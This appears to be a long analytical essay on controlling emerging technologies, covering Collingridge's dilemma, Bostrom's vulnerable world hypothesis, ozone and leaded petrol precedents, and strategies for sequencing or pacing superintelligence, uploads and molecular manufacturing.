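Biologists acted early on mirror bacteria, while governments acted late on the atomic bomb. Both approaches have drawbacks, which David Collingridge called the dilemma of control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes the main passage. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects "to warrant controlling its development". By the time those effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

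His example was the car. In 1908 its makers could easily have changed the design, but they could not have predicted how millions of cars would pollute the air. The pollution is now well known, but change is difficult because whole cities depend on cars.

Collingridge argued that established technologies are hard to control mainly because they come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. He called this entrenchment. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists other causes he named. Competing firms perfect the technology they already share instead of exploring alternatives. Experts who work for a technology's owners shield it from criticism. Large projects take years to build and cost too much to abandon. Planners can also create the demand they predict. For example, an electricity company that fears shortages builds extra power stations,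 customers get used to plentiful power, and demand grows, which seems to confirm the company's forecast.

### Choosing what can be corrected

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could correct, because he assumed they would make mistakes and did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. A decision is easy to correct if people would discover a mistake quickly and could repair the damage at little cost. When nobody could estimate the repair cost, he recommended options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less money. Many small units also leave more choices open than a few huge ones, so he was wary of nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle.

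Building small, cheap units is good advice for owners who may want to change course, because such units are easy to give up. It can be bad advice for a government that wants to stop other people, because the units are also hard to find and take away. Inspectors can find a hall of 5,000 centrifuges much more easily than a molecular factory on a desk.

Croy objects that the advice requires the predictions that Collingridge thought impossible. Someone who could not foresee smog in 1908 could not have estimated the cost of monitoring it, and so could not have known which design would be easiest to correct or how much to pay for easier correction. Croy thinks most technologies fall between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. The effects of an electric car in 1990, for example, were much easier to predict than those of the first cars had been. He recommends developing several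 alternatives at once and making sure that some are easy to correct.

Croy's middle ground describes molecular factories and uploads fairly well. Freitas calculated the waste heat of replicators that nobody has built, and an upload would be a file, so its owner could copy it. People have known about such dangers for decades but have lacked evidence strong enough to persuade a government to give something up, especially after Joy and others got the dates wrong.

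Collingridge wanted the groups affected by a technology to share power over it. Genus and Stirling point out that he did not explain how to decide who is affected or how to give those groups influence against large firms and ministries. His preference for small steps also fits poorly with problems like climate change, which call for large and rapid ones. Genus and Stirling conclude that democracy is the most responsible way to govern innovation. But democracy within one country would give no say to future children whose genes parents may edit in 2040, or to foreigners who might face that country's molecular weapons.

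### Why control gets harder

The bomb, encryption and the three future technologies suggest six reasons why a technology gets harder to control after it is deployed. Collingridge's account of entrenchment covers only some of them.

Some technologies can multiply. Drexler estimated that a stock of molecular factories could double every 10,000 seconds. At that rate, an air force that destroyed 99% of the stock would set its owner back by only about 18 hours, provided the remaining factories still had power and materials.

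Knowledge of how to make something can remain after the thing itself is destroyed. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons, but the engineers who had built them still knew how to build them.

People who use these technologies can also gain an advantage over those who don't. If embryo selection became accurate, for example, a couple who refused it on principle would put their own child at a disadvantage and have almost no effect on what other families did.

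Dependence works differently, because people keep using a technology they would gladly give up. A bank that learns its encryption is weak has to keep using it until the bank and its customers have a replacement, because without any encryption the customers could not log in safely at all.

The people a technology affects may band together to defend it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that tests Collingridge's dilemma against forty years of experience, describes how interest groups, usually owners and workers, form around a technology and resist controls. If a government tried to end uploading, the uploads themselves would resist, and they would be defending their lives rather than their profits.

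Finally, the first owners may become strong enough to block any rule. For example, the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized can veto any attempt by the UN Security Council to punish them. The bomb explains only part of their position, because they were important powers before they had it. A country that got molecular factories first might owe nearly all its power to them.

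Lock-in becomes likely when several of these six factors are present together. Uploads could eventually have all six. Embryo selection has hardly any of them yet, because polygenic scores predict traits too weakly to give users much advantage.

### Six technologies compared

The entries for technologies that nobody has built are judgements based on the forecasts and calculations in earlier sections, and on the assumption that each technology works.

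| Technology | Speed of spread | Reversibility | Visibility to inspectors | Physical bottleneck | Benefit given up by abstaining | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular manufacturing | Days or weeks | Low, because one surviving factory could rebuild the stock | Good for large plants, poor for desktop ones | The first factory, then electricity | Very large | Potentially everyone |
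| Embryo selection | Years | High | Good for clinics, poor for the ranking itself | Eggs and IVF | Small today | Children whose parents cannot afford it |
| Heritable editing | Generations | None for the child, high for the population while edits are rare | Good for licensed clinics, poor for secret ones | IVF and skilled staff | Small for most couples | The edited child, then descendants |
| Uploads | Months, for copies of a few people | Very low | Fair at first, then poor | Scanners, then chips | Very large | Uploads and displaced workers |
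| Nuclear weapons | Decades | Fair for weapons, none for knowledge | Good for most fuel plants | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Large for a threatened state | People in and near the target |
| Mirror bacteria | Unknown, but without human help | Perhaps none after release | Poor | Making the first cell | Very small | Everyone, and many animals and plants |

Heritable editing could be among the easier of these technologies for humanity as a whole to stop, because edits would spread only over generations, although many people think of it as the irreversible one. Someone trying to delete a harmful upload would have to find every copy, and could never be sure that none remained.

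Scarce fuel has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, while the protection against mirror bacteria is that hardly anyone has a reason to make them. That protection would fail if one determined group wanted them, and an inspector might not notice the laboratory where they were being made.

A technology may also become harder to detect as it matures. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. Collingridge assumed that people learn more about a technology as it matures. They would learn more about what uploads can do, but they might lose track of where the uploads are as each one came to need fewer chips. Uranium enrichment has already become easier to hide, because a modern centrifuge plant uses roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that older plants needed for the same work.

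The differences in the last column affect whether anyone will act, because governments often learn about a harm from its victims' complaints. An upload held captive could not complain, and a child who lost a university place to a genetically selected rival would never know why.

### Attackers, rivals and everyone else

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could not have confiscated all the world's glass, metal and batteries. In reality, bomb fuel turned out to be scarce, which Bostrom attributes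 to luck rather than good policy.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless two current conditions change. States cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a crime, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

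The danger may come from a few destructive people. If one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon, that is about 8,000 people worldwide. Bostrom argues that reducing their number would help surprisingly little, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause devastation. If it could take anywhere from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the number of would-be attackers lowers the chance of devastation by only about five percentage points.

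Rival states are dangerous even when their leaders are ordinary, because a new technology can tempt them to strike first. Bostrom's example is a technology that would have let either Cold War superpower destroy all the other's missile submarines, so that whoever struck first could escape retaliation. He suggests that molecular manufacturing might create the same temptation.

Large numbers of ordinary users can also cause a disaster that none of them intends. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a little money but devastates civilization if half of humanity does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% of income might tempt half of all people. If people became more altruistic, so that it took a saving of 2% to tempt half of them, the change would prevent disaster only when the saving fell between the old threshold and the new one.

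He also includes accidents that even careful, cooperating people might cause. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it released 15 million because they had misjudged one ingredient. Mirror bacteria might have caused a far worse accident of this kind if researchers had made them before studying the risk.

Molecular manufacturing could bring all of these dangers, so no single remedy would be enough. The harms of enhancement would come mainly from ordinary use, and a world of anxious, competing parents would probably never meet Bostrom's definition of devastation. A world that exploited billions of uploads might not meet it either, because their work could raise output while they suffered. His hypothesis is useful for thinking about weapons, but it leaves out much of what could go wrong with enhancement and uploading.

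### Watching everyone

Bostrom thinks the only general defence against a few destructive people may be to watch everyone. In his example, each person wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings, and if it detects something suspicious, an officer can speak to the wearer or send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He adds that governments might get only days or hours of warning before an attack, so they would have to build the system in advance, though they might leave it mostly unused.

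Bostrom describes this system without recommending it. He concedes that it could help a dictator survive a rebellion or help a majority suppress unpopular beliefs. A world government could be worse, because if bad rulers captured it, there would be no rival country left to show people a better way. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve each use of the recordings. That would help while the bodies remained independent, but a ruler who already controlled the police might soon control them too.

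The system would also make mistakes. If it identified all 8,000 would-be attackers but wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for every attacker. Most might only have to answer an officer's question. But Bostrom expects that after attackers had destroyed several cities, the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each plotter, which is still only a tenth of the number the system would flag.

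In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that oppressive surveillance could create the enemies it was meant to catch. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth, years after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is poor evidence about terrorism, though it is plausible that persecution makes some people violent. But if Bostrom is right that halving the number of would-be attackers would achieve little, doubling it would do comparably little harm, at least with the most destructive weapons, so the risk of tyranny is a stronger objection to surveillance.

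Ćirković would rather identify black balls before anyone draws them, by mapping which inventions lead to which others. Such a map could show funders what to avoid, as the report on mirror bacteria did, but it could also show an attacker where to look. The physicist Leo Szilard faced this problem in the 1930s. He asked colleagues not to publish on nuclear chain reactions, but he could hardly persuade them without explaining the danger.

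Neither proposal deals well with rival states. Bostrom admits that stronger policing at home might make war worse, since a government that controls its people thoroughly can tax and conscript them more easily. The tags would also miss some ordinary harms. They would record what people do and type, but an upload could run for years in a data centre without anyone touching a keyboard.

### Ozone and leaded petrol

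Rich democracies have cut many kinds of pollution since the 1970s, so *Social Control of Technological Risks* rejects the extreme version of the dilemma, in which control becomes impossible once a technology is in wide use. These democracies did best when the harm worked in a familiar way, even if the technology was new. For example, engineers can predict much of a new kind of engine's effect on the air from the fuel it burns. They did worse when scientists discovered an unfamiliar kind of harm from a product already in wide use.

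Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, were a difficult case of this kind. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland showed that CFCs could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit these chemicals, in 1987. Every UN member eventually joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the substances the treaty covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

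A few chemical companies made most of the gases and could sell replacements. The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join, and rich members later helped poorer ones pay for the change. Scientists could also detect cheating from a distance, because the gases mix into the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell again within about two years.

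Leaded petrol took much longer to remove, despite early warnings. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s to make engines run better. The BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?* describes deaths at the factories that made the additive, and workers at one plant who hallucinated insects so often that people called the plant "the house of butterflies". According to the European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson told a conference in 1925 that lead was as serious a threat to public health as infectious disease. He predicted that the poisoning would develop gradually and insidiously.

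Collingridge's dilemma only partly explains this delay, because experts suspected the harm while the product was still new. Collingridge's point about experts explains more. Genus and Stirling recount that Robert Kehoe, a scientist who worked for the company that sold the additive, dominated research on lead in the 1930s and his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

Better evidence came half a century later. Sutton's history for *Chemistry World* describes how Herbert Needleman measured lead in thousands of children's milk teeth. The IQs of the more exposed children averaged four points lower. The Lead Industries Association asked Congress to drop or delay planned regulation. Comparing children from different neighbourhoods could not prove that lead caused the whole gap, though later research confirmed that lead damages children's brains. Parents might gain about four points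 by using a good genetic score to choose the best of ten embryos, but removing lead from petrol helped children without their parents having to pay.

By then the industry had a powerful opponent in the carmakers. From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruined the converters, so carmakers needed unleaded petrol on sale everywhere. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, partly because food companies also stopped sealing cans with lead solder. Even so, Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, did not stop until 2021.

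Both products had substitutes that kept the benefit without the harm, so neither was double-edged in the narrow sense. Some uses of the future technologies also have substitutes. A fixed molecular factory could replace a free-living replicator, as Phoenix and Drexler proposed. Employers could use AI that has no feelings instead of uploads that do, if anyone could tell whether an AI has feelings. But any substitute for a factory that makes almost anything would also make weapons possible, and someone who wants to outlive their body would not accept an AI assistant instead of an upload.

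CFCs and lead also could not copy themselves. Once factories stopped making them, the amount in use began to fall, and giving them up did not weaken any army. The damage built up slowly enough that governments could take thirteen years to get from Molina and Rowland's warning to the treaty, but they might have less than a month to act if a rival had a self-copying factory.

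## Which technology first, and what to do beforehand

With so little time to react, governments would do better to prepare beforehand or to arrange for another technology to come first. Bostrom explored the second option in *Superintelligence* (2014). He supposed that as long as research continues, people will eventually invent every important technology that is possible. Refusing to build one would then leave it for somebody else, but people might still influence the order in which technologies arrive. He recommended differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

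Cryptographers had a small success of this kind when they finished new encryption standards before anyone had a quantum computer able to break the old ones. IFP, an American think tank, applies the same reasoning to AI. It argues that the order in which AI gains abilities may matter as much as which abilities it gains, and it wants the United States to speed up the defensive ones. Developing defenses first is harder when attackers and defenders need the same knowledge, as they would with molecular weapons.

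### Superintelligence before or after

Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could design defences against molecular weapons and help police molecular factories. The factories could do much less to make superintelligence safe, and the faster computers they produced might make it more dangerous. If the factories came first, people would have to survive them without a superintelligence's help and then survive superintelligence as well.

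Suppose superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and molecular manufacturing carries a 5% risk unless a superintelligence already exists to remove it. The total risk is then 10% if superintelligence comes first and 14.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.90) if molecular manufacturing does. Developing molecular manufacturing first would be safer only if it cut the later risk from superintelligence to below about 5%.

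The argument depends on superintelligence removing the other danger. Bostrom and colleagues warn that superintelligence could also help someone discover a "doomsday device" that is cheap to build once invented, and that stopping people from building one might take extreme surveillance and cooperation. If several companies or countries developed superintelligence within months of one another, one might design a weapon before the others had built a defence. A single leader could avoid that race, but everyone else would have to trust the leader with enormous power.

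### Risks that grow with time and risks met once

Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from remaining in a certain situation, so it builds up with time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth in the next thousand years than in the next ten. A step risk, such as that of creating the first superintelligence, comes from making a particular change and ends once the change is complete. Hurrying reduces a state risk but may not reduce a step risk. Bostrom points out that running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger.

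Suppose the world without superintelligence has a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of catastrophe during a ten-year wait is then 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2%. The delay is worthwhile if people use it to cut the step risk of creating superintelligence by at least roughly that much. If the step risk were 10%, it would have to fall below about 8.2%. Over a century, the chance of catastrophe would be about 18%, so waiting that long would not be justified even if it eliminated the 10% step risk.

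Nobody knows the true figures. If the yearly risk were 1%, a ten-year delay would add a risk of nearly 10%, and almost no improvement in safety could make up for that. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to part of the book, gives a reason to think the yearly risk is higher than it looks. Astronomers see no sign of alien civilizations, so perhaps something usually destroys them before they spread through space. It is unlikely to be a runaway superintelligence, which would probably spread visibly too, so it might be some other danger that we have yet to meet. But life may instead be very unlikely to begin, in which case the absence of visible aliens is not evidence about our future.

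### Smarter people first

Some people would like humans to become more intelligent before they try to build superintelligence. Enhanced scientists would presumably speed up dangerous AI research as well as safety research. Bostrom thought they might still help on balance, because safety depends more on foresight. Engineers can make AI more capable by trial and error, but a fatal mistake with a superintelligence would leave nobody to try again.

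A small average gain in IQ could greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. If every child gained 5 IQ points, the share scoring above 145 would rise from about 0.13% to 0.38%, nearly three times as many. But if only 1% of children gained those 5 points, the number scoring above 145 would rise by less than 2%.

The main problem is time. A child conceived now through embryo selection would turn 25 in about 2052. Delaying superintelligence until then would mean a total risk of about 5%, at the yearly risk used above, and would require an international agreement lasting a generation. A drug that made adults more intelligent would work much sooner, but nobody has developed one.

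Greater intelligence might also fail to produce wiser decisions. Niels Bohr foresaw the nuclear arms race, but Roosevelt and Churchill rejected his advice. Enhanced scientists might likewise foresee dangers but not prevent them, if leaders ignored them or if the scientists themselves wanted to win a race.

### Uploads first

Others have hoped to create uploads before superintelligence and let them grow more capable. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom considered three possible advantages of this approach: we understand the behavior of human minds better than that of new kinds of AI, uploads would have human values, and the change might happen more slowly.

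Bostrom doubted all three. Nobody knows how an upload would behave after programmers modified it. An emulation good enough to do useful work might still fail to reproduce the original person's values, and many people have bad values to begin with. A slower change would give people more time to respond, but it would also make several rival powers more likely to share control, which he considered dangerous.

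Uploading first would also leave a second transition, because someone might still build superintelligence later. If uploading carried a 4% risk of catastrophe and then reduced the risk from superintelligence from 10% to 5%, the total risk would be 8.8%, slightly below the 10% from going straight to superintelligence. If it reduced the later risk only to 8%, the total would be 11.7%. Uploads might handle the second transition well, since they could think faster than biological people and would be closer to the new AI in ability. Bostrom concluded that uploading probably lowered the risk of the first transition but its effect on the total risk was unclear.

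His discussion assumed that uploads could arrive first, which now seems very unlikely. According to the 2026 memo that estimated an early upload would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips, AI should match human ability within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. The first human emulation would then take at least six more months, and more realistically over a year, even with superintelligent help. The 20,000 chips needed to run one upload could instead run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. Slight errors in how the emulated neurons learn might also change the upload's personality, much as long-term drug use can, so people could not safely assume it was still the trustworthy person they had scanned.

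Opponents of emulation research also object that, long before anyone could copy a whole person, researchers would understand parts of the brain well enough for AI companies to use what they had learned. Filling gaps in an emulation with machine learning would make it more capable but less human, which would defeat the purpose. They conclude that the research would be harmful unless it succeeded completely, and that partial success is much more likely. The risk may be smaller for mapping the brain's wiring than for discovering how the brain learns.

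These two objections partly conflict. The memo estimated that spending $100 million on emulation would bring human-level AI forward by only about a day, so the harm that opponents of emulation fear would be small at that scale. The benefit would be small too, because the same money would bring the first upload forward by only about a week. The estimates are rough, and the author made many of them with the help of an AI model. But uploading could come before superintelligence only if governments stopped AI development for many years, and a government able to do that might prefer to spend the time working directly on making AI safe.

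### What can wait for better AI

Superintelligence might solve many of these problems faster than people can, so working on them now could be a waste. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of searching for new drugs by hand just before AI learns to do it. MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave problems to later AI unless the problems will arise, or a good opportunity to deal with them will pass, before AI can help.

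Early decisions can close off opportunities by setting precedents. The last major treaty on outer space, for example, has hardly changed in nearly 60 years. Some work takes time that AI cannot easily shorten, such as negotiating a treaty or waiting for a bad leader's term to end. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because the winner has little reason to share. Before the outcome is known, two countries racing towards superintelligence might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting wealth and power to a 20% chance of having all of it.

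MacAskill and Moorhouse think nanotechnology will probably arrive late in a technology explosion, so preparing for it now has limited value, although a few people should become experts. They consider digital minds more urgent. Putting off work on nanotechnology is reasonable for the engineering, but their point about bargains also applies to an agreement to share molecular factories. Whether to prepare now therefore depends on the task as well as the technology.

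| Task | Can it wait for better AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Designing defences against molecular weapons | Mostly | AI could do the calculations much faster |
| Agreeing to share molecular factories | No | The leader will have less reason to agree later |
| Working out how to emulate neurons | Mostly | AI could analyse the data and plan the experiments |
| Giving uploads legal protection | No | Owners will resist once they profit from uploads |
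| Testing polygenic scores on siblings | No | Companies already sell the scores |
| Following edited children into old age | Partly | AI can analyse the results, but the children still have to grow old |

They also propose ways to make people better at handling whatever comes. Developers could prioritize AI tools that check claims, make forecasts and help rivals negotiate. Civil servants could get access to the best models and learn to use them before a crisis. Governments could agree in advance on a sign that the explosion had begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, so that nobody could keep dismissing each new advance as minor. AI researchers could form a union and refuse to work for reckless companies, though this would be much less effective once AI could replace them.

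One proposal is to set minimum design standards for digital minds. A mind that can feel should be able to express its interests accurately, refuse a task for good reason and say that it wants to leave its situation. The law might also forbid anyone to restart a copy that had objected to being restarted, though this would work only if an inspector could find out what the copy had said.

### Slowing down

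Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous technologies. The proposed moratoria on embryo editing and mirror bacteria are limited versions of that idea that leave the rest of science free to continue. Slowing AI would delay all three technologies, along with the cures and defences that AI might produce. It would help only if people used the extra time well.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three ways to avoid the most chaotic pace of change. A leading country could build up a long lead and then slow down at the critical moment, after promising to share power and benefits with other countries. Countries could agree to require safety tests before release. Or developers could start the intelligence explosion sooner, so that it uses up the easy improvements gradually instead of all at once. This last option is risky because it leaves less time to prepare, and the gentler change might not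 happen.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole industry.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, or how reliably the model does what its makers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, after training each model that advances the frontier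 before using it to improve later ones. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much time these measures would gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

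| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can do all AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do all AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The six-week delay gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues. Researchers can also keep using their previous model while they wait, and it is only slightly worse. Lifland thought the estimate of two to three days was a little too low. The figures for superintelligence do not independently confirm his, because both come from the same model.

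Amodei has said that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and none of these measures would gain nearly that much time. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he says that Anthropic is offering to slow from 90 to about 85 kilometres an hour when it ought to stop.

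Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. In an announcement quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the Americans adopted a 60-day wait, they would lose four months, or between a third and two thirds of that lead. Amodei's company would lose a great deal of money by stopping, but that does not affect the arithmetic.

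A pause of several years would therefore need China's agreement. An analysis from Fudan University likewise concludes that both countries must take part. Lifland would have American companies pause research first, to show they were serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, they would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), his group has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

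Each side would also need proof that the other had slowed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic pointed to treaties on nuclear missiles as a loose model but gave few details. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not occasional decisions to slow down. Inspectors could look for the many chips and large power supply that training a leading model requires, much as nuclear inspectors look for enrichment plants. They would have more trouble detecting a small team finding ways to train models with fewer chips.

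Even with a delay until 2040, enhanced people and uploads would not arrive first. A child conceived today would be only about thirteen by then, and Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is several years after that. But fourteen years would be enough time to negotiate treaties, build registers of chips and learn much more about making AI safe.

### The case for not waiting

Supporters of permissionless innovation, a phrase that the American policy analyst Adam Thierer popularized, think people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can show that serious harm is likely. The precautionary principle instead requires developers to show first that a technology is safe. Thierer and other supporters of permissionless innovation argue that regulators cannot foresee a technology's effects any better than its inventors can, and that people usually adapt. An essay from the Institute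 for Ethics and Emerging Technologies goes further and treats even existential risk as an "unprecedented opportunity" to extend human abilities.

Caution also harms people, but they are harder to identify, because someone who dies because a cure came late rarely knows that it could have come sooner. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but still wants AI companies to slow down.

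About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise prevent all these deaths. For people alive today, who also face the 0.2% yearly risk from before, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the 10% to about 9.1%, and a ten-year delay if it cut the 10% to about 1%. On these assumptions, people who care only about those now living should accept a short delay that clearly improves safety but be very doubtful about a long one.

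The calculation favours speed too much. Superintelligence would not prevent every death on the day it arrived, because new treatments would still need trials and factories. During a pause in building stronger AI, doctors and scientists could also keep searching for cures with the AI they already had. And if future generations count as well, the ten-year delay only has to cut the risk to about 8.2% to be worthwhile, as in the first example. Much of the disagreement about speed is therefore about whose lives to count. People alive today still have good reason to fear a catastrophe, since they would lose the centuries of life they might have gained from superintelligence.

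Permissionless innovation works best for decisions that can be corrected, which Collingridge favoured. Doctors could stop prescribing a memory drug that proved harmful, but nobody could recall a self-copying weapon or a stolen upload. The case for permissionless innovation is also weaker when one person chooses the risk and another bears it, as with an edited embryo.

### What each strategy takes for granted

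| Strategy | Alignment | Coordination | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence first | It works at the first attempt | Little at first, if one trustworthy group leads | Defences arrive before new weapons spread |
| Enhanced people first | Smarter people would make it more likely to work | Countries hold back AI for a generation | AI would otherwise arrive too soon |
| Uploads first | Uploads keep the values of the people scanned | Countries hold back AI until uploads work | Emulation takes years, not many decades |
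| Leave problems to later AI | It works well enough to trust AI's advice | People can still agree after one side is ahead | AI's help arrives before the danger |
| Slow or pause AI | More time makes it safer | The United States and China both comply | The pause starts before AI can improve itself unaided |
| Give up particular technologies | Nobody's AI builds them anyway | Nearly every capable country agrees | Agreement comes before the technology is easy to make |
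| Permissionless innovation | Developers correct failures as they appear | Very little | Harm appears slowly enough to correct |

Developing superintelligence first and leaving problems for later AI to solve are the two strategies that depend most heavily on alignment, and both fail if alignment fails. A pause depends less on alignment but much more on cooperation between rival governments. None of the options in the table is good for someone who doubts both that engineers can align AI and that rival governments will cooperate.

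Governments can take some steps without choosing a strategy. A register of powerful chips would help verify a pause, and would still help inspectors find captive uploads if there were no pause. Countries could promise now to share the benefits of the first molecular factory, and would lose almost nothing if nobody ever built one. A country that later gained overwhelming power might ignore it, so the promise would need provisions that take effect before then, such as joint laboratories and inspections.
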